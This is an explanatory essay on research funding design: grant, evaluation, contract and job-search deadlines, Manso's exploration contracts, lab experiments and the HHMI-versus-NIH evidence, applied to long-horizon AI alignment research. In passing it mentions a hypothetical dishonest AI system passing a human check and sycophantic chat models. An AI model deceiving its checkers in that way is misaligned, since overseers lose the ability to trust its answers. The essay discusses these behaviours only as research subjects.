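# Institutions that protect long-term AI safety research from short career deadlines

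## What is a career clock, and what does it do to long research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers do it inside AI companies, at universities and non-profits, and alone on grants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, an international grant programme for this research. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* prioritises two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

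Some AI safety research shows results within months. For example, a researcher can measure how often a chat model flatters its users, write up the result and hear from colleagues whether the measurement holds. Other work needs years before anyone can judge it, such as a theory of how people could check the answers of a system that knows far more than they do. The horizon of a line of research is the time between starting it and being able to tell whether it worked.

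A career clock is the date by which a researcher must show results to keep funding, a post or a reputation. When that date comes before the work's worth is known, funders and employers tend to judge the work by what is visible, usually papers. Researchers who expect this often switch to a proxy problem, an easier one that they work on instead of the one they meant to solve. Shelter is any arrangement that postpones the deadline or makes missing it less damaging.

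University tenure shows how strongly a career deadline can shape research. An American professor on the tenure track has a fixed number of years to win a permanent post, and must leave if denied. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines. Their publication rates rose steeply through the probationary years and typically peaked the year before tenure. The pattern was the same for people six and fourteen years past the doctorate, so it follows the deadline more closely than career age. Tenure dates were not assigned at random, which weakens the evidence that the deadline caused the pattern. The main sample also includes only people who won tenure, so the study provides little information about those who left without it.

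### Four clocks

A researcher on short-term money usually lives with four clocks, and they need not run out on the same day.

The grant clock runs out when the money does. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports that the median grant lasts three years at about 150 of the largest US research universities. Alignment grants are often shorter. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general and four to six months for those it funds directly. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026), a philanthropic call from Schmidt Sciences, offers one to three years. In *ryancarey's shortform*, an undated Effective Altruism Forum post, ryancarey gave a personal impression, not a count, that the norm for individuals was around 12 months and that even the largest organisations went back to Open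 Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research) every two to four years.

The evaluation clock runs out each time someone checks the work, which can happen many times during a grant. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports. Recipients typically have a monthly call with a research sponsor from UK AISI, and at the end the project team checks the final report against the agreed outcomes. If a recipient cannot complete the project, a formal review follows, and the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the recipient has valid reasons. These terms leave some room for honest failure, and UK AISI accepts code, experiments and prototypes as well as papers. Still, a researcher who reads the terms at the start will want milestones she is sure to reach.

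The contract clock runs out when an employer is no longer obliged to pay a salary, and this can cut a grant short. Lead applicants to the Alignment Project must hold an employment contract for the whole length of the grant, and moving to another university terminates the funding agreement. Someone with eighteen months left in a post therefore cannot lead a two-year project unless the employer extends the contract. The grant itself can also be too short, since the money may support a PhD student but will not cover a full four-year PhD.

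The job-search clock runs out when a hiring committee opens a researcher's file, and committees reward publications. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, point out that CVs list scholarly outputs, "not hours worked or risky undertakings gone bust". Grant applications also ask about past work. UK AISI asks applicants for the five previous outputs most relevant to the proposal. No single funder controls this clock, because a researcher may next work for any employer.

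It matters whether an institution extends a researcher's grant or their job. Myers and Tham asked 4,175 US professors to imagine a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length set at random, and to choose the two most important changes it would allow in their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue riskier projects, but only if they already had tenure. The effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. The grants were hypothetical, only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and all respondents had a university salary or something like it. A researcher who lives on the grant might respond more strongly, or might behave like the professors without tenure.

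### One grant, month by month

Ruth, an invented researcher, has a twelve-month grant and a university contract that ends with it. Her funder wants a progress report in month six and a renewal application in month eight. She wants to find out how a person could check an AI system's answer to a question the person cannot answer, and she expects this to take about three years.

Ruth spends the first month reading, and she writes down three precise ways to state the problem. In the second month, a colleague finds a flaw in the best one, a case where a dishonest system would pass the check. Ruth now understands the problem better, but she has no finished work to show.

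She then counts backwards. An application in month eight is far stronger with a finished paper, so the paper must be out in month seven. Writing it and answering colleagues' comments will take month six and most of month seven, the experiments will take months four and five, and preparing them will take month three. She has to settle on a topic by the end of month two, which leaves only the first eight weeks of a twelve-month grant for trying ideas that may turn out to be wrong.

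Ruth can't get a paper out of the checking problem on that schedule, but she can get one by measuring how often current chat models give up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, which is known as sycophancy. This resembles her real question, since both concern whether a model's answer can be trusted under pressure. It is easier to study because she knows the correct answers, which she doesn't in the checking problem.

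She builds the test questions in month three and runs the models in months four and five. She knows she can publish whatever she finds, because it would be a warning if the models often give way and a useful surprise if they seldom do. Her report in month six lists every milestone as complete. If she had stayed with the checking problem, it would have listed two failed formulations and a third in doubt. The paper goes online in month seven, and she applies in month eight.

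A researcher who applies for funding on the last day of month eight could have to wait until month twelve to start, at the slowest pace planned for the Alignment Project's first round. Applications for that round closed on 10 September 2025, and applicants were to hear between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks later. Signing the agreement and starting work could take up to four more weeks. Other funders answer faster. In *April 2023*, Bergal (2023) gave a median response time of 29 days for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees include AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools promised a first reply within six to eight weeks, followed by further questions for promising applicants.

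The answer may not depend on Ruth's work alone. Bergal also reported that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available to projects of its kind. The programme may also no longer exist. On 20 February 2026, UK ministers announced the Alignment Project's first 60 awards and a second round to come, in the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI now says on its website, in *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. So in months nine to twelve Ruth applies for jobs as insurance, with the sycophancy paper at the top of her CV.

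Some made-up odds show why her choice is sensible. Suppose she has a 60% chance of renewal with a new paper and 15% without one. Suppose also that the sycophancy project has an 80% chance of producing a paper by month seven, and the checking problem 10%. Her chance of renewal is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 51%, if she works on sycophancy, and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 19.5%, if she works on the checking problem. The checking problem needs three years and therefore two renewals. If the odds stay the same each time, she gets both renewals about one time in four by working on proxy problems like sycophancy, and about one time in twenty-six by working on the checking problem. But if she works on proxies, she will have barely begun the checking problem by the end of year three.

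Switching in year two, once the renewal is safe, would still be difficult. The renewal application had to be feasible, with clear outputs and a convincing track record, so the obvious proposal was a larger study of sycophancy. She therefore starts year two with new milestones on the proxy problem and another application due in month eight.

Ruth's funder is also acting reasonably. Gross and Bergstrom model a scientific community that can see what researchers discover but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. A researcher with no results may have worked hard on a risky project or done very little. Rewarding output keeps people working, but it also pushes them towards projects that reliably produce evidence of work. The model treats all scientists as alike and gives each a single study, so it leaves out researchers who balance a risky project with two safe papers. It also best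 fits judges who see little of the work itself. A funder who talks to Ruth every month could learn that she is working hard on something difficult, and could then excuse a month seven without results. Funders could also choose to treat the monthly calls as one more deadline.

### Four designs and the clocks they move

Four arrangements try to change Ruth's arithmetic.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, one technical goal and a fixed lifespan of some years. It hires people for that goal, and its managers decide whether to continue or stop the work at go/no-go points, whose dates and criteria they set in advance.

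A multi-year fellowship pays a person for several years, usually with wide freedom over the choice of problem.

An endowed institute covers its expenses with the yearly return on its invested capital, called an endowment, so it can pay researchers without raising a new grant for each project.

A funder tolerates failure if it doesn't withdraw support because early work failed. It can do this without giving longer grants than other funders. The theory of why this might produce bolder research concerns the trade-off between trying unknown methods and using known ones.

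| Design | Grant clock | Evaluation clock | Contract clock | Job-search clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organisation | Moves to the end of the organisation's life | Changes to go/no-go points on the technical goal | Moves, at most to the end of the organisation's life | Comes later, for the whole team at once |
| Multi-year fellowship | Moves to the end of the fellowship | Moves if the terms ask for few reports | Left alone, unless a host employs the fellow throughout | Comes later, with the same demand for publications |
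| Endowed institute | Largely disappears for work the endowment covers | Depends on the institute's own reviews | Moves only with long or permanent posts | Fades for permanent staff, comes later for others |
| Funder who accepts failure | Same date, but renewal depends less on success | Missing it costs less | Left alone | Left alone |

These entries are based on how each design works on paper, and real organisations set their own terms. As the last column shows, only a permanent post removes the job search, and most shelters end. A fellow who spends four years on one hard question and then enters the market with no papers has postponed the problem and perhaps made it worse. Some programmes try to address this. MATS, best known for short fellowships that pair newer researchers with mentors, also runs a residency for experienced people. It describes the residency as a place for calculated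 risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes", and promises in the same passage that every resident will leave with a substantial body of reviewable work. That promise helps residents with their next job search but somewhat limits the risks they can take.

### What counts as a result

The most direct sign that a shelter worked is that a researcher chooses a different problem, as when Ruth starts on the checking question in month three and stays with it. Tripodi and colleagues counted such changes among professors by linking papers that cited the same sources, sorting each person's papers into topics, and noting which topics appeared before tenure, after it, or both. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about one-third dropped at least one, while nearly all continued an old one. Researchers change topics for many reasons,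 so a count like this is little evidence of a shelter's effect unless it is compared with a count for similar researchers who had no shelter.

After tenure, the same professors produced more novel research than before, but a smaller share of their papers reached the top 5% by citations in their field and year. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a funder values exploration or citations. The choice matters more for alignment funders, because citations come soonest to short-horizon work, which protection from career deadlines is supposed to make less necessary. They would do well to choose a measure before awarding grants.

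A third result is that people stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is a high figure for a programme whose current round lasts ten weeks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. But it is self-reported, and MATS selects applicants who already want such careers, so the share who would have stayed anyway is unknown. MATS also says that over 80% of fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the first ten weeks. Nor does the figure measure what people work on, since Ruth would count as staying in the field if she did sycophancy studies for a decade.

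The last of the four results is a wrong idea abandoned early. It may be the most valuable, but it leaves the least trace, because a dropped line of research seldom becomes a paper and can look like an unfinished project under a milestone contract. Writing up Ruth's failed formulation from month two would save the next person some weeks, but nothing in her grant, contract or job search gives her a reason to do it. An organisation that wants credit for stopping early has to keep its own record of what it tried, when and why it stopped, and what the people did next.

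## Why would tolerating failure lead to bolder research?

Ruth dropped the checking problem because two failed formulations would probably have lost her the renewal. A funder could have promised to overlook them, but the same promise would protect a researcher who did nothing all year. Economists call the bolder choice exploration (trying a method of unknown worth) and the safer one exploitation (using a method of known worth). In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how a funder who wants exploration should pay someone facing this choice.

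Manso's model has a funder, a researcher and two periods of work. In each period the researcher uses the known method, tries the new one or makes no effort, and either succeeds or fails. The known method has a fixed chance of success, while the new method's chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the known one. The funder sees the results but not the researcher's choices, so pay can depend only on the results.

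### How long before exploring pays

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds only 10% of the time. Its first trial has a 34% chance of success (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). The chance that its next trial works rises to about 74% after a success and falls to about 14% after a failure. So the researcher keeps the new method if the first trial succeeds and otherwise goes back to the known one.

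If she tries the new method first, she can expect 0.34 successes in the first period. In the second, she can expect 0.25 from the cases where the trial succeeds and she keeps the new method (0.34 × 0.74), and 0.33 from the cases where it fails and she goes back to the known method (0.66 × 0.5). The total over two periods is 0.92, against 1.0 if she had used the known method throughout.

| Periods | New method first | Known method only | New method first, job ends if the first trial fails | Known method only, job ends if the first trial fails |
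|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 1.25 |

Trying the new method gives the researcher 0.16 fewer successes in the first period and 0.08 more in every later one, so it breaks even over three periods and comes out ahead over four. (Dropping the new method after a failure in the second period as well would add about 0.03 to the four-period gain.) But if a first failure ends the job, the new method stays 0.16 behind however long the job would have lasted, because the researcher can no longer fall back on the known method, and that option was half the value of exploring. With these numbers, a ten-year post that ends at the first failure encourages exploration no more than a two-year one.

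Manso also notes that exploration is worth more to a team than to one person, because everyone can adopt a method that works. In the two-period example, the explorer loses 0.08 successes, while each colleague who waits and copies a successful method gains 0.08. Two such colleagues are enough to make the group better off. A funder who cares about a whole field may therefore want a researcher to explore even when exploring is not in her own interest.

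### What the contract pays for

Manso illustrates his contracts with a known method that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds 30% of the time at first and 70% after a success. A researcher who makes no effort succeeds 25% of the time. The table below comes from putting those probabilities into his formulas and assuming that each method takes one unit of effort per period.

| Results, in order | Cheapest pay that gets the known method used | Cheapest pay that gets the new method tried |
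|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

Ordinary performance pay of four units per success gets a researcher to use the known method. Getting her to try the new one takes a different pay scheme, in which a success followed by a failure earns less than a failure followed by a success, and less even than two failures.

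The funder pays nothing for an early success because doing so would encourage the researcher to use the known method, which is more likely to produce one. An early failure is better evidence that she tried the new method, since it happens 70% of the time with that method and 50% with the known one. Two successes in a row are slightly more common with the known method. But paying only for failure would tempt her to do nothing, so the funder also promises a large sum for two successes, which she would seldom achieve without effort.

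Manso finds that the funder should reward early failure only when it is stronger evidence of exploration than two successes would be and the researcher would otherwise be tempted to use the known method. Otherwise, it is cheaper to ignore early failure and pay for late success. His formulas give the cheapest way to get exploration, but not whether exploration is worth having. With the probabilities in the table, trying the new method yields an average of 0.86 successes over two periods and costs the funder an average of 4.7 units of pay, compared with 1.0 successes and 4 units for the known method.

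The contract also requires the funder to commit to both periods in advance. A funder who can only promise one period at a time has to pay for immediate success, which favours the known method, or for immediate failure, which favours idleness. With Manso's numbers, a series of one-period contracts gets the new method tried only if the researcher finds it less than about 28% as burdensome as the known one. This is a serious problem for alignment grants with annual renewals, even when each grant is generous.

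Job security has a more mixed effect, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards safe methods. Manso finds that if idleness is the main danger, a funder should dismiss people more readily than the value of their future work alone would justify, but if playing safe is the main danger, it should sometimes keep people it would rather let go. In both cases the researcher needs to hear quickly that a trial has failed so that she can change course.

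People also have to believe that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The team still worried about what the rest of the bank would think, much as a researcher with a tolerant funder still has to worry about hiring committees.

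### Testing the contract with a lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested whether people respond to such contracts as the theory predicts. Volunteers at a Harvard Business School laboratory ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use, and then saw their profit. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried other locations. The most profitable location was the school, which needed a very different recipe.

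Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to one of five pay schemes in a 20-period game, which paid about $24 on average for an hour. One group got a fixed wage, and a second got half the profits from all 20 periods. A third had an "exploration contract", which paid half the profits from the last ten periods only, so early losses didn't reduce their pay. The other two groups had the same contract, but their game would end after ten periods if their profits fell below a threshold that they could reach without exploring. One of these two groups would receive 250 francs, the game's currency, if that happened.

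| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, first ten periods | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract, early end for low profits | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Same, with a payment on ending | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract also produced the highest average profit per period, at 111 francs, against 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for the share of all profits. People on a fixed wage could fail without losing pay, but they had less reason to learn from their failures. They spent less time on each decision (24 seconds against 31), and only 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% on the exploration contract.

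The threat of an early end undid most of the contract's benefit, which fits the four-period example above. The evidence that compensation restores that benefit is weaker. The 45% and 65% figures leave out people whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location choices after ten periods, the payment made no statistically significant difference to whether people found the school.

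The pay scheme might have given people a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the exploration contract and the profit share, and had each roll a die to decide which they got. The gap remained, with 69% of those on the exploration contract ending at the school, against 39% of those on the profit share.

A second experiment, with 30 people in Los Angeles, followed Manso's two-period model exactly. Players could look for gold in a mountain that paid out half the time, or in an unknown one that would pay out either every time or never. When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of paying out every time, 24 players tried it first under an exploration contract, compared with nine under ordinary performance pay. When the chance was only 5%, the exploration contract was worse for the funder, whose expected profit was 59 units instead of 76, and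 17 players chose to stay at home in the first period. So tolerating failure only benefits the funder if the unknown method has a reasonable chance of working.

These are short games with small sums, and the players knew their profit after every round. The lemonade result also has not yet been independently confirmed. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore began a new trial in March 2025, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as ongoing under the title *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. Outside the laboratory, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found a similar pattern among US life scientists with long, forgiving funding (*Incentives and Creativity*, 2011).

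### The case for a funder who can stop

Tolerating failure makes researchers more willing to start bold projects, but it may make funders less willing to pay for them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf modeled this conflict using investors and entrepreneurs in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), and returned to it in *Innovation Policies* (2017). In their model, an investor pays for a project's first stage, then uses the results to decide whether to pay for the second. Some investors have a reputation or a bureaucracy that makes it hard to stop, so they continue even after a failure. Entrepreneurs like such investors and will give up a larger share of the company to get one. But those investors need a larger share because they expect to pay for some second stages that lose money.

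In a hypothetical project, the first stage costs 10 and has a one in five chance of success. The second stage costs 40. The finished project is worth 225 if the first stage succeeded and nothing if it failed. A funder that always finishes what it starts would spend 50 for an average return of 45, so it would not start the project. A funder that can stop after a failed first stage spends 10 plus one-fifth of 40, or 18 on average, for the same average return. With a budget of 900, it can start 50 such projects and expect ten to pass the first stage. A funder that had to finish every project could start only 18 and would expect fewer than four to pass.

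The power to stop is valuable because the first stage reveals so much. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf distinguish how much a first stage reveals from how risky the project is. If the funder learns nothing from a long shot's first stage, the chance to stop halfway adds no value. They call one project more experimental than another with the same average value when its value after an early success is much higher than after an early failure. Funders who can't stop will tend to turn down the more experimental projects.

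They suggest that the same thing happens when institutions choose people. They say the University of Chicago's doctoral programme has a reputation for cutting many students after the general exams, while MIT graduates most of those it admits. They expect Chicago to take more unconventional applicants because it can later drop those who do poorly, though they offer this as an illustration and did not test it. They also show that funders competing for applicants could all choose to be tolerant, leaving no money for the most experimental projects.

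Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's conclusion applies to funders who need projects to pay for themselves. They name universities and governments as exceptions, because these can tolerate failure and still fund radical work. Philanthropic funders of alignment research are in a similar position because they have no investors to repay. But their budgets are limited, so every failed project they continue to fund takes money from one they could have started.

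In the model, stopping a failed project is better when the loss from finishing it would exceed the harm to the researcher from being stopped. Tolerance is probably better in Ruth's case, because another year costs the funder one salary, her first failures are weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved, and losing the grant could end her research career. The case for stopping is stronger when a cheap test has just failed and an organisation wants to hire twenty engineers. Funders do stop projects. For example, ARIA, a British government research agency, cancelled a planned AI safety organisation.

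A funder can often reconcile the two arguments by stopping the project and keeping the researcher. When a new method fails, Manso's explorer goes back to the known one and keeps her job, and that security is what makes exploring worthwhile. In the example with a budget of 900, suppose the funder gives each researcher whose project it stops another 5 units to find something else to work on. The average cost of a project rises from 18 to 22, and the funder can still start about 40. This approach requires a funder who can tell a failed idea from a failed researcher, and whose staff will say plainly that an idea has failed.

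### What if nobody can recognise a success?

In Manso's model and in the lemonade game, everyone agrees on what happened. In alignment theory, there is often no such agreement. If Ruth found a promising solution to the checking problem, her colleagues could look for flaws, but finding none would not prove that the method works. The real test might have to wait for systems that don't exist yet. Manso raises a related difficulty about lower-level employees in large companies. There may be no verifiable measure of their long-term performance on which to base a contract.

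Even a modest error rate matters. Suppose that, in the first worked example, colleagues misjudge one in five first trials, mistaking a success for a failure or the reverse, and the researcher follows their verdict. The new method then needs eleven periods to break even instead of three. If they misjudge one in four, it never breaks even. Running several trials before deciding would help if the errors were independent, but colleagues who share the same intuitions may make the same mistake every time.

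Under these conditions, a funder can easily tolerate failure but can't easily promise to pay for late success, because nobody can say when to pay. Tolerating failure without that promise is much like the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, which was better for exploration than a share of all profits but led to less careful work than the exploration contract. A funder might instead pay for intermediate successes, such as papers, but that would bring back the incentive to work on proxy problems.

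Proxy problems also show where Manso's model overvalues the safe choice. Manso assumes a success is equally valuable whichever method produced it, but a good sycophancy paper doesn't answer Ruth's checking question. If the funder values a proxy success at half a real one, trying the new method is better over two periods in the worked example, by 0.76 to 0.50. But Ruth's pay and prospects still depend on papers. If hiring committees count both kinds of paper the same, the new method is worth 0.92 to her and sycophancy 1.0, so she stays with sycophancy.

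Failures in alignment theory can be easier to recognise than successes. The counterexample that defeated Ruth's best formulation in month two was a definite result that any colleague could check, so a funder could pay for precise proposals together with their counterexamples. The risk is that researchers would write weak proposals in order to refute them. Manso's contract guards against such abuse with a large payment for late success, but alignment funders find that part hardest to write.

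Funders can instead judge the work more directly. Manso notes that a funder with some information about what the researcher is doing should base pay partly on that information, and more so as it improves. Monthly calls like UK AISI's could provide this information if the person on the call understands the research. Funders can also look for people who would work on the hard problem anyway. In the lemonade experiment, 65% of the fixed-wage players who kept good records ended at the school, against 47% of those who didn't, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

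## What does long, forgiving funding do in other sciences?

Unlike the players at the lemonade stand, scientists can wait years to learn whether an idea was good. The investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit that funds biomedical research, is the closest match in working science to Manso's exploration contract. Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with similar biologists who depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main source of grants for medical and biological research.

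### Two ways to fund a biologist

The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a project. In 2007 it averaged $225,000 a year, excluding overheads. Applicants set out their experiments far in advance, and review panels often want preliminary results before funding a project. HHMI instead pays for a person, who stays at her university, typically runs a lab of 10 to 25 people, and can drop one idea for another without asking permission.

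| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | A particular project | A person |
| Time to renewal | Usually three to five years | Five years for most, three or seven for some ranks |
| What reviewers look at | A long list of accomplishments and a detailed plan | Five papers, a short plan and an oral defence before senior scientists |
| Time to review | At least three months | Six weeks |
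| After a refusal | The money stops | Funding tapers off over two years |

The average investigator published 29 papers in the first five years, so the five-paper limit meant that nobody could win renewal just by publishing more.

Azoulay and colleagues checked HHMI's renewal decisions to see whether its panels punished early failure despite these rules. At the first review, 15.5% of investigators lost their appointments, and 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second. Each extra paper among the 1% most cited in its year raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points at the second review but made no detectable difference at the first. Investigators could therefore spend their first five years on work that failed, but would have trouble getting renewed after ten years of failure.

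Azoulay and colleagues illustrate the other regime with the story of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his funding would have ended if the results had come too late. Other scientists may have taken the same risk and failed, and we are less likely to hear about them.

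### How the comparison worked

Universities nominated candidates for HHMI, and a jury looked for people who had an independent research programme and at least one widely cited paper written without their mentors. Comparing HHMI investigators with ordinary NIH grantees would therefore mostly measure how well HHMI chose, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with winners of five early-career prizes in the same fields, including the Pew and Searle scholarships. The prizes were worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still had to raise money elsewhere, mostly from NIH. The sample had 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 prize winners.

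Even so, before appointment the HHMI investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this difference in two ways.

One was to give more weight to the prize winners who were more likely to become HHMI investigators. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from publications, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of lab. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped four investigators whose records were too strong for any prize winner to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

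The other correction, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the investigators go from two top papers a year to five, while the prize winners go from two to four. The estimated effect is one paper a year, because the investigators would presumably have gained the other two anyway. This method removes lasting differences between the groups, such as talent or ambition, but not differences that appear later, as would happen if the jury was good at choosing people who were about to do their best work.

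### More hits, more papers, some new topics

The table gives the estimated effect of an HHMI appointment on the number of papers a scientist published, as a percentage. The last column combines both corrections and is the estimate Azoulay and colleagues prefer.

| Papers | Direct comparison | Weighted | Change over time | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +52% | +25% | +19% | +39% |
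| Top 5% by citations | +108% | +67% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% by citations | +162% | +126% | +44% | +97% |
| Bottom 25% by citations | +20% | +17% | +21% | +17% |

In every column the effect is largest for the most cited papers. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the published margin of error around the 97% figure runs from roughly 23% to 215%. The figures for the bottom quarter are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because scientists this good seldom write papers that get three citations or fewer.

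For about three years after appointment, the investigators and the weighted prize winners published at much the same rate. The prize winners may have been slightly ahead in the most cited papers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The investigators moved ahead only in the fourth or fifth year. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay. Some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, which suggests that they did not fully trust the first review to be lenient until they had passed it. Others had started on a new disease or model organism at once.

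The paper measures failure by counting "flops", papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before appointment. HHMI investigators had about a third more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues treat as evidence of riskier bets. But their total output, with the same weighting, was also about 25% higher, so the share of their papers that flopped was only 4 to 9% higher. That is weak evidence of more failure, although the count would miss projects that failed completely, since these may never become papers.

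The evidence on topics comes from the subject keywords that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers. Of the investigators' keywords in 1998–2006, 8.5% were ones the same scientist had already used in 1986–94, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. The gap remained after the weighting. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work. The investigators' keywords were newer to science as a whole, but the difference was small and statistically significant under only some of the methods.

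HHMI investigators also applied for fewer R01 grants than the prize winners between 2003 and 2008 (3.2 compared with 5.1), and NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a sign that NIH reviewers dislike exploratory work. They concede in a footnote that people with HHMI money may simply put less effort into NIH applications.

### Did HHMI make them better or just find them?

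The best-known criticism of the study comes from José Luis Ricón, who reviewed it on his blog, Nintil. He thinks the headline figure may be too good to be true, and he worried that no one seemed to have seriously tried to find fault with a paper that had more than 400 citations.

Ricón's main objection is that HHMI's jury may have chosen people using information that Azoulay and colleagues couldn't see. Their weighting assumes that the jury relied on things they could also see, such as citations and funding, but the jury read proposals and could form a personal impression of each candidate. The statistical model of who got appointed accounts for only about 16% of the variation, and Ricón doubts that the rest is chance. He compares the prize winners to fund managers with five good years behind them, some skilled and some lucky, whose past returns look the same. If the jury could tell the difference,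 HHMI got the skilled ones and the comparison group got the lucky ones, whose results then fell back to normal.

The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Luck should fade from the first year, but the two groups kept pace with each other for three. Publication delays make the timing harder to interpret, because papers from the first year or two report work begun before the appointment. The shift in topics is also hard to explain by talent alone. Azoulay and colleagues add that similar juries had assessed both groups, and that the groups were well matched on the novelty of their topics before appointment. They acknowledge that none of this rules out a jury that can recognise explorers early.

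Ricón also prefers the unweighted change over time, which puts the gain in top papers at a little over 40% instead of 97%, because he thinks it is less open to bias from existing trends. Azoulay and colleagues disagree because HHMI tended to appoint people just after an unusually productive few years. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore measures them against their own best period and probably understates the effect. Both estimates are worth citing, and even 40% would be a large gain if the change in funding terms caused it.

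Some of the contrast between HHMI and NIH is also out of date. The investigators are from the mid-1990s, and the description of NIH draws on grants going back decades. By the time Ricón wrote, fewer than 10% of R01 grants ran for three years or less. HHMI also now lets scientists apply without a university's nomination, which makes it more likely that people who already like to explore will apply.

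HHMI's research budgets are generous, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that its investigators publish no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees do. They argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if really new ideas are scarce, but they don't report top papers per dollar, the figure a funder would most want.

Ricón found some evidence on this point in evaluations of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which resembles HHMI's programme but lasts at most five years. One evaluation compared 35 people who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with finalists who missed out, HHMI investigators, and R01 holders with similar records, and had 94 experts rate 1,923 of their papers. Three-quarters of the award winners' papers scored above a level that only a quarter of the matched R01 holders' papers reached. But the same money spent on randomly chosen R01 grants would have produced about twice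 as many papers and usually more citations in total. The evaluation could therefore support either kind of grant, depending on whether a funder wants breakthroughs or a steady supply of useful results.

An earlier evaluation found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants went on to do at least part of the research they had proposed, with other grants or no funding, but only 24% did all of it. Of 21 award winners asked, seven had changed what they were working on and six thought their project had failed.

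Azoulay and colleagues, like Ricón, doubt whether the HHMI model scales. HHMI's first-round candidates are already exceptional, and its feedback takes up the time of elite scientists. Azoulay and colleagues expect the quality of that feedback to drop if the programme grew quickly. They also note that a public agency has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to politicians, and that a specific project is easier to defend than a person. Ricón still thinks the number of scientists who would benefit is probably larger than the roughly 250 HHMI investigators and 50 Pioneer Award holders of the time, even if it is far smaller than the number NIH supports.

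### Length, money or tolerance?

HHMI investigators get more money, more time, more freedom, better feedback and a forgiving first review together, and the study doesn't show which of these caused the results. Other studies have looked at these features separately.

Myers and Tham provide the cleanest test of length, because they varied the length and size of the hypothetical grants in their survey independently. Across all professors, length had no detectable effect on willingness to pursue riskier projects. The effect of doubling a grant's length on that willingness was about seven percentage points greater among tenured professors than among untenured ones.

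Doubling the length of a grant slowed people down, cutting the share of professors who would use it to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. That would suit Ruth, who needs time to find out that an idea is wrong, but it is less welcome to a funder who needs the answer soon.

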